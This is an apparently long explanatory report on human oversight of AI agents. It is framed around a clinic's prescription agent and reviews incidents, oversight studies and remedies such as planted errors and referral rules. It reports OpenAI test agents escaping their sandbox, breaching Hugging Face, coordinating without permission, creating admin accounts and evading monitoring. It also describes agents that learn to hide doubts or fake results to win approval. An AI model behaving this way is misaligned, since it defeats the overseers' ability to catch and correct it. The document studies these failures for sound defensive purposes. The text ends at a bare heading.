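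People also disagree about who should control the stop button. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer should decide when an agent is part of a company's software, and notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. At the clinic, a shutdown by the designer would stop a dangerous agent but leave 200 requests a day with no one assigned to them. The clinic needs its own stop control and enough staff to take over the work.

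### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its own agents, and the episode shows how slowly even a well-resourced designer can respond. The agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off when they escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Homeland Security News Wire reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

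OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which people noticed something and what they did.

| Date | Who noticed what | What OpenAI halted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a test | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | The service, which OpenAI took offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
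| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in | Nothing; OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | The tests, and the agents' access to the internet |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI traced related versions of the main model involved | All work with that family of models; staff found and shut down a last version on 29 July |

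OpenAI took 23 days to halt the tests after its monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June. People reviewed the alert and identified the right test, but they didn't think the alert was serious enough to stop testing. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

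Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the agent's designer, did. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that they had already been revoked. Each company had half of the evidence, and the clinic and the pharmacy would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

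Ending the tests wasn't enough, either. On 20 July OpenAI's staff also removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used to exchange messages. The day before, agents in a separate test had used material that earlier agents left behind.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That period excludes the decision to let the test continue in June and the response after 19 July. The agents were also research systems without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way. It is better evidence about response times, because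 those depended mostly on people and procedures.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted model development twice in three months, first after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, and again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the second halt hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. As a result of its continuing review of past activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The review therefore found much that live monitoring had missed, but too late to prevent it.

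OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October after what The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes as improvements to monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which stresses that research settings differ from those in which customers use its models.

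In these pauses, OpenAI used a power that only the designer has, since no customer could have halted the training. But OpenAI also set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met that condition. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

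## How often human overseers catch an agent's mistakes

OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents after the 27 June alert, but they misjudged how serious it was. A few experiments since 2025 have measured how often overseers judge correctly, usually by planting mistakes for them to find.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The researchers had chosen the agent's code in advance. Two functions were correct. Two failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The other two had a "silent" defect: they passed the check but were wrong. One of these was meant to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

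Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily recognised that the visibly failing functions were faulty and couldn't hand one in until it passed the check, but the paper gives no comparable rate for these functions. Confidence scores, reported only for silent defects, averaged 4.13 out of 5. Participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%), and those who fixed one were only slightly more confident. If doctors are similar, asking one how sure she is about a renewal would reveal little about whether she had overlooked something.

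The paper distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer could see them do, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. If a doctor scrolls through a patient's record and feels thorough but misses the patient's ulcer, she has shown perceived and behavioural oversight but not effective oversight.

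The researchers traced where the checking broke down in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
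| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so skipped checks explain few of the misses. More often, participants checked without a particular fault in mind, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A participant could expose the refund defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would have passed.

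Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. An employer that judged overseers by how busy they looked could therefore easily reward those who miss more defects. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish tasks where participants caught the defect from those where they missed it.

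The 39% averages very different results. Participants caught the refund defect in 75% of cases, but only 8% noticed that a timetable function merged classes that ran back to back. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. A third of the functions had a silent defect, probably far more than a good agent would produce, and people may look less carefully when mistakes are rarer. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

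### How developers save themselves work

Developers rarely have time to check everything. The developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They talked more about reviewing than about the other three forms of oversight in the study, which were setting controls, planning and monitoring. They found reviewing hard because they hadn't written the code. They also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts.

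To cope, the developers took four shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

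Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the tests, which shows the danger of relying on them. One participant in that study assumed the solution was correct because it had passed. Several of the interviewed developers, however, recognised that relying on tests is only as good as the tests themselves, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked.

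Dhanorkar and Passi describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents do too much for anyone to check it all. That defence is fair for a prototype nobody depends on, but weaker for a prescription. The interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and so did the researchers.

Shortcuts may work worst for the most serious mistakes. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to each rate some of 23 kinds of failure. The users generally expected the more severe kinds to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Users rated an agent's bypassing of security controls as the most severe failure, and only 5 of the 17 who assessed it had experienced it. The ratings are impressions rather than measured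 detection rates, and users can't report failures they never noticed. But if the impressions are right, an overseer's average catch rate overstates how well she protects people from the worst mistakes.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The best evidence that supervision can help comes from a study of "dark patterns", web designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, let continue or skip if they disagreed with what it did.

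Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. However, their detailed results show that supervising participants did better in ten tasks, worse in two and the same in four, where all participants avoided the manipulation whether or not they were supervising. Averaged over all 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

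Operator deserves part of the credit. In an earlier phase, without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. The averages differ sharply between these groups:

| Manipulations | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator had avoided unsupervised | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

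In the first group, a supervisor mostly had to let the agent continue. In the second, where the user's judgement mattered most, participants did better with the agent than alone but still fell for nearly half of the manipulations. On a site that falsely suggested they had to register, however, avoidance fell from 40% alone to 25% with the agent.

Participants often helped by being cautious. They stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided some manipulations they hadn't identified. But supervision also narrowed their attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. At the clinic, a doctor who read only the documents the agent had opened would miss the hospital letter,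 which it hadn't opened.

Only about a dozen people did each task in each condition, so differences on single tasks could be due to chance. Participants used fictional personal details, and the agent's mistakes had no real consequences for them. The study also used recordings, so participants did not experience the waiting and unpredictability of a live agent, as those in the earlier comparison of four oversight strategies did.

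### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The clinic's doctor would make the first mistake if she read the letter about the ulcer but approved the renewal because the agent recommended it. She would make the second if she never looked for letters because the agent hadn't flagged any.

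Mitchell and colleagues describe two related tendencies. With anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. With complacency, they monitor a system less closely, typically after it has worked well for a while. Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of this to the fast, habitual thinking that people mostly use for routine decisions. An overseer needs slower, deliberate thinking to notice an exception, which is hard to switch to in the middle of a task.

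Overseers can also miss mistakes for reasons other than bias. Someone who checks a reliable agent less often may be making sensible use of their time. In interviews before the coding experiment, one person described checking an AI system's work at first, then deciding to leave the work to it once it was doing well. The clearest candidates for automation bias in the experiment are the five tasks in which participants had evidence of the defect in front of them and didn't recognise it, but they may have found the evidence hard to interpret. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because everyone who judged the code knew that an agent had written it.

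Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" suggests that the problem grows as machines improve. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Suppose the clinic's agent takes over all but 20 of the 200 daily requests. The doctor has more time for each of the 20, but she no longer sees the ordinary cases from which she learned to recognise an unusual one.

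### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that an overseer needs knowledge of the work, awareness of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it. Delegating the work gives her less practice at it, watching passively makes her less aware, and routine approvals weaken her habit of questioning. New staff may be worse off, because they may never acquire the knowledge. The paper contains no new experiment and relies on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

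Direct evidence of lost skill is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found it in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

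The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Among doctors working without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the season might explain some of the difference. Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they used it, according to The Hospitalist. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful even with AI. In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

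These doctors were also doing a task with AI's help, whereas an overseer supervises an agent that does the task for her. She gets less practice, so she might lose more skill, but the study didn't measure that. AI may also have a different effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The evidence gives some support to the idea that relying on AI can weaken a skill, but it doesn't establish whether overseeing agents does so, or how quickly.

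### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, and that people will learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the person has to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so fast. This doubt seems well founded for a clinic whose supplier might replace the agent's model just as the doctor has learned its typical mistakes.

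The coding experiment offers some evidence for each side. People can evidently improve within an hour or two, since participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. One participant began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly.

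Participants who often delegated work to agents were not measurably better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. The benefit of seeing a failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct function in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

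These results are consistent if people adapt when they learn what they have missed, and not merely by using agents more. In ordinary work, they seldom find out. If the doctor approves the blood thinner and the patient bleeds a week later in another town, she may never hear about it and so believe the renewal went well. People may adapt much better where mistakes are discovered quickly, as when faulty code crashes the same afternoon.

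### A feedback loop through training

Poor oversight could also change the agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents in use by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which a tired overseer approves an action without much thought and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours whatever made approval easy, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next overseer even less likely to object.

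A developer could train an agent to leave doubts out of its summaries without intending to. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10 of every 100 actions, and overseers approve all the correct ones. When its summaries mention doubts, overseers catch 4 of the 10 mistakes and approve 96 actions. With smoother summaries that omit the doubts, they catch 2 and approve 98. Training the agent to maximise approvals would favour the smoother summaries, although the agent is no more accurate and eight mistakes get through instead of six.

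Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't document a complete case, but there is evidence for some of its parts. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and other work in which agents hid failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results. An agent trained on approvals might similarly learn which kinds of mistake overseers rarely inspect.

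The loop also depends on what developers reward. A developer could train a coding agent on whether its code still worked a month later, a measure that a tired reviewer can't influence by clicking "approve". Feedback from other AI models would also reduce the effect of careless approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that using it would weaken human feedback as a way to correct the system.

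### What may not hold outside programming

The coding experiment, the developer interviews and Anthropic's test of approval fatigue all concern programming. Mittal and colleagues also drew their list of failures from Reddit communities that lean towards coding. The study of manipulative websites instead used everyday tasks such as shopping and subscribing. The colonoscopy study involved real patients but no agent. None of this research measured how often a doctor catches the mistakes of an agent that renews prescriptions.

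Programmers can run code on invented cases before anyone depends on it, but the doctor can't test the tablets before the patient takes them. Her task may be easier in another way. Finding a silent defect in code can require someone to imagine a case that nobody has mentioned, whereas the man's ulcer is recorded in the hospital letter. If she opens it, she should know from her training why the ulcer matters. She also has more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a laboratory.

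The agent's mistakes are probably harder for her to catch because they are rare. If the agent is wrong in 1% of the clinic's 200 daily requests, she has to find two faulty renewals among 198 sound ones. Catch rates in the coding experiment ranged from 75% for the easiest defects to 8% for the hardest. At those rates, she would miss between one faulty renewal every two days and nearly two a day. That range is too wide for the clinic to decide how much to rely on her, and her own confidence is unlikely to provide a better estimate.

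## What an overseer needs in order to do the job

The clinic and its supplier decide how many requests the doctor receives and what she can see when she reviews them. These decisions affect whether she catches most of the agent's mistakes or very few. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough to tell when and how), self-control (she is able to act on her decision) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

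### The four conditions at the clinic

Causal power can take different forms. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that someone can disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. An example would be a "Cancel" button that stays on the doctor's screen after the renewal has reached the pharmacy. If she reads the letter about the ulcer and presses the button, the man still collects his tablets. Lack of real choice may also change how overseers see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw less of a causal link between themselves and the crash.

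Epistemic access means knowing enough about the agent, the risks and the available interventions. Gaube and colleagues point out that information has to be available, and that the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The hospital letter could fail to help at any of these points. The agent's summary might omit it, it might be the fourteenth of twenty attachments, or a trainee might read it without realising that an ulcer makes a blood thinner dangerous. A better screen can fix the first two problems, but the trainee needs more medical knowledge.

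An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The doctor might have a working "Refuse" button and the letter in front of her, but if this is her 150th renewal of the day, she may click "Approve" before she has taken in the word "ulcer".

A doctor can be alert and well informed and still lack fitting intentions. If the clinic pays her a bonus for clearing the queue by noon, she may approve a renewal she has doubts about. Refusing every request just to be safe wouldn't be fitting either, since patients need their medicines. Employers have some influence over an overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy, but acknowledges that good design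 may not stop someone with bad intentions.

Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a doctor whose screen hid the letter would bear little or no moral responsibility for the bleed, though they caution that legal responsibility can differ.

The account leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, instead defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The clinic could use the four conditions to find out why oversight is failing, but it would have to count mistakes to know whether a change had helped.

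### How many hours review takes

Suppose 20 clinics share one agent that handles 4,000 requests a day, and a proper review takes a doctor three minutes. Reviewing every request would take 200 hours, a full eight-hour day for 25 doctors. If the agent refers 5% of requests to doctors and handles the rest alone, they have 200 to review, which takes 10 hours. Anaesthesia has limits on how many cases one doctor may supervise at once, but neither the AI Act nor Singapore's framework sets such a limit for agents.

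The 10 hours are well spent only if the referral rule picks out requests the agent got wrong. Suppose the agent gets 1% of requests wrong, or 40 a day. Referring a random 5% of all requests would send the doctors about two of those mistakes. If a better rule sends them 20 and they catch 80% of those, they stop 16 and the other 24 go out. The overall catch rate is the share of mistakes that reach the doctors multiplied by the share of those they catch, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Under this rule, the rate couldn't exceed 50% even if the doctors caught every mistake sent to them.

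Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At 4,000 requests a day, that would be about 78 hours of daily review for the first and 59 for the second. Presumably the second system was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. An operator choosing between agents should therefore ask how much review each needs, as well as how often it is right.

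Programmers have found ways to reduce the load. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, developed a framework from observing 19 experienced developers and then applied it to discussions on Reddit. The Reddit developers put more effort into planning, gave some of the supervision to other agents, and turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable instructions. The clinics could likewise add a rule whenever doctors keep correcting the same mistake. This would shorten the queue without requiring anyone to review faster.

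### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. Here the signal is a mistake by the agent. Each action gives the doctor some evidence of a mistake, and she stops the action if that evidence passes her threshold.

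An overseer's decision is a "hit" if she stops a wrong action, a "miss" if she lets one through, and a "false alarm" if she stops a correct one. Her hit rate is the share of wrong actions she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions she stops.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong. With a hit rate of 80%, she catches 8 errors and misses 2. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, she also stops about 50 of the 990 correct actions. Only 8 of her roughly 58 stops, or about one in seven, are right.

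If e is the agent's error rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of stops that are right is eH / (eH + (1 − e)F). H is 80% and F is 5% throughout the table.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct actions stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | About 50 | 14%, or one in seven |
| 1 | 0.8 | About 50 | 1.6%, or one in 63 |

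The doctor is equally good at her job in every row. But as the agent improves, more of her stops are unnecessary, so she and her employer may conclude that she is too cautious. A good referral rule raises the share of stops that are right. In the example with 20 clinics, 20 of the 200 referred requests are wrong, or 10%, so about 64% of the doctors' stops would be right.

The theory also distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell right actions from wrong ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she stops actions. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) defines sensitivity (d′) as the distance between the average strength of evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent. If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both cases, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve.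 For the doctor, that is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

She could keep the same sensitivity and change only her threshold:

| Her threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Result for 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only on strong evidence | 56% | 1% | About 6 errors caught, 10 correct actions stopped |
| As in the first example | 80% | 5% | 8 errors caught, about 50 correct actions stopped |
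| Stops on weak evidence | 95% | 20% | 9 or 10 errors caught, 198 correct actions stopped |

In the last row, the doctor catches 1.5 more errors on average than in the middle row and stops about 149 more correct actions, or roughly 99 for each extra error caught. That could be worthwhile for a blood thinner but probably not for a skin cream. Telling the doctor to be more careful may only lower her threshold for stopping an action, whereas putting the hospital letter on her screen could increase her sensitivity, so that she catches more errors without more false alarms.

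These calculations assume that everyone agrees which actions are wrong. Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

### When mistakes are rare

A doctor's hit rate may not stay at 80% as the agent improves and its mistakes become rarer. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the "prevalence effect". In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images. The students weren't medical experts, but the mistakes of an agent that is wrong 1% of the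 time would be much rarer than the cancerous images were in this experiment.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority view of seven students, the miss rate at 10% prevalence went up. If three reviewers each independently have a probability p of catching a mistake, at least two catch it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. For example, three reviewers who each catch 40% of mistakes would catch only 35% by majority vote.

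The clinics could instead let any one of the three stop a renewal. The same reviewers would then catch 78% of mistakes, but if each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate would be about 14%. The gain would be smaller if all three tended to miss the same mistakes, as people who see the same mix of cases may well do.

### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help overseers of agents but don't test them in their paper. One is to plant known mistakes, or "canaries", in the agent's output and check whether the overseer catches them. If she misses one, the operator could give her a break, a different task or more training.

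Epping and colleagues ran the closest thing to a field test, an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes images with known answers among unlabelled ones, and uses the known images to give feedback and rank the contestants. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but the researchers set their share of the known images at either 20% or 50%. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images when that share was 50%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

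The extra feedback seems to have worked at least partly by lowering people's thresholds, because it produced a more even balance between misses and false alarms. The participants judged single images rather than supervising an agent. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, a company that labels medical data.

For the doctor who reviews 1,000 actions, 50 planted errors would raise the number of wrong actions from 10 to 60. If she still caught errors and wrongly stopped correct actions at the same rates, about half of her stops would be right instead of one in seven, which might keep her from giving up on stopping actions. The clinic could also estimate what share of errors she catches. If she caught 40 of the 50, it could be about 95% confident that her true rate for such errors was between 69% and 91%.

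The software would have to block every planted renewal, even if she approved it. The planted renewals would also need to resemble real mistakes, or she might learn to recognise them. It is also unclear how long a planted renewal keeps people alert.

Planted errors could help regulators too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. A clinic that already plants errors could show a regulator its results with little extra work.

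### Other remedies

To counter anchoring, the doctor could read the patient's record and write down whether she would renew, refuse or call him in before she sees the agent's proposal. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly counters anchoring, although people accept such systems less readily. This evidence comes from people using AI advice, which is similar to reviewing a referred renewal but quite different from watching an agent work through dozens of steps. Deciding first helps only if the agent hasn't chosen which documents she reads.

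Training can include practice on the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues report that this can help people recognise such mistakes later, but that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies.

Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks are meant to preserve attention. The case for them seems strong. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) notes that people become less vigilant over time in a variety of repetitive visual tasks, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. But specialists may be different. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined real screening work and found that experts raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, with no significant change in the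 share of cancers they found. None of these studies tested breaks or rotation for people who oversee agents, so a clinic that introduces them should compare catch rates before and after.

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, so that someone in the organisation still understands it. The doctors might handle every request themselves one morning a week. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection without AI fell after doctors had begun using it. That is a reason to try regular practice, but the study didn't test whether it would have prevented the fall.

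The last remedy is to separate the overseer from anyone who gains when she approves. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to correct unfairness in an AI system's ratings but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Neither paper measures how many more mistakes a separate overseer catches. Separation can also leave her knowing less about the work, so the clinics would do better to swap doctors among themselves than to hire an outsider with no experience of renewing prescriptions.

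Research on overseeing agents offers little more guidance. Dhanorkar and Passi observe that most work on AI oversight is either controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

### What the remedies cost

These remedies take time, but they need not use up all the time that agents save. For the 20 clinics, reviewing the referred requests takes 10 hours a day. Suppose the clinics add 20 planted errors (1 hour), a random check of 200 renewals that the agent sent without review (10 hours), and 100 requests that doctors handle from scratch at six minutes each (10 hours). The total is 31 hours, about three times the original figure but less than a sixth of the 200 hours that full review would take.

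The objection is stronger for a single clinic. Its share of the 31 hours would be about an hour and a half a day, but someone would still have to invent convincing fake patients and train the doctors. That work takes just as long when there are fewer requests. The clinic could share the fake patients with other clinics or get them from the supplier. If the agent saves time only when nobody checks it properly, the clinic should give it a narrower task.

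Monitoring also has drawbacks for the overseers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an overseer's reviews get shorter, whether she disagrees with the agent less often, and whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people are judged by it. For example, a doctor whose employer times her reviews could leave each letter open for three minutes without reading it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report explaining each override may stop overriding the system.

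A clinic could limit the harm by pooling results across doctors, deleting individual records quickly and agreeing with the doctors not to use them in appraisals. When a doctor misses a planted error, the software could suggest a break without telling her manager. The clinic would find it harder to identify a doctor who needs retraining, but doctors might be more willing to accept the tests. The clinic should also count false alarms alongside caught errors, because otherwise a doctor worried about her job could get a perfect score by stopping every renewal.

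## How affected people can influence an agent before it is used

Before a doctor starts reviewing the agent's work, the clinic decides which requests the agent may refuse and how it tells patients the outcome. Patients are affected by those decisions and may know things the clinic has overlooked, for instance that many older patients never open text messages. How much they can change the decisions depends on the power the clinic or the law gives them.

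### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks forms of participation by how much power people have over the result. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its city programmes. At the time, officials often invited residents of poor districts to meetings about rebuilding their neighbourhoods without letting them change the plans.

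| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on a committee that exists to endorse the plan |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Activities meant to change their attitudes and leave the plan alone |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Facts about the plan, with little chance to respond |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to give their views, with no assurance that anyone will act on them |
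| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few seats or an advisory role, while officials keep the final decision |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Joint decisions that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | The main say over a particular decision, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of the programme |

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real life might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures power, not the quality of decisions. A panel of patients in full control could easily make a worse choice about drug doses than a pharmacist. Still, the ladder makes some comparisons easy. For example, Utah's medical licensing board hadn't reached the third rung, since it learned from the news that an AI chatbot was renewing prescriptions.

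*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses a shorter scale of participation for AI projects, taken from Delgado and colleagues. The lowest level is consultation, which resembles the user research most teams already do. The middle level is inclusion, where people outside the development team influence the product. The highest is collaboration, where they help to decide its scope and purpose through a long partnership. Collaboration depends on timing as well as power, since a panel that meets after a clinic has signed a contract has little influence left over the agent's purpose.

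### The fundamental rights impact assessment

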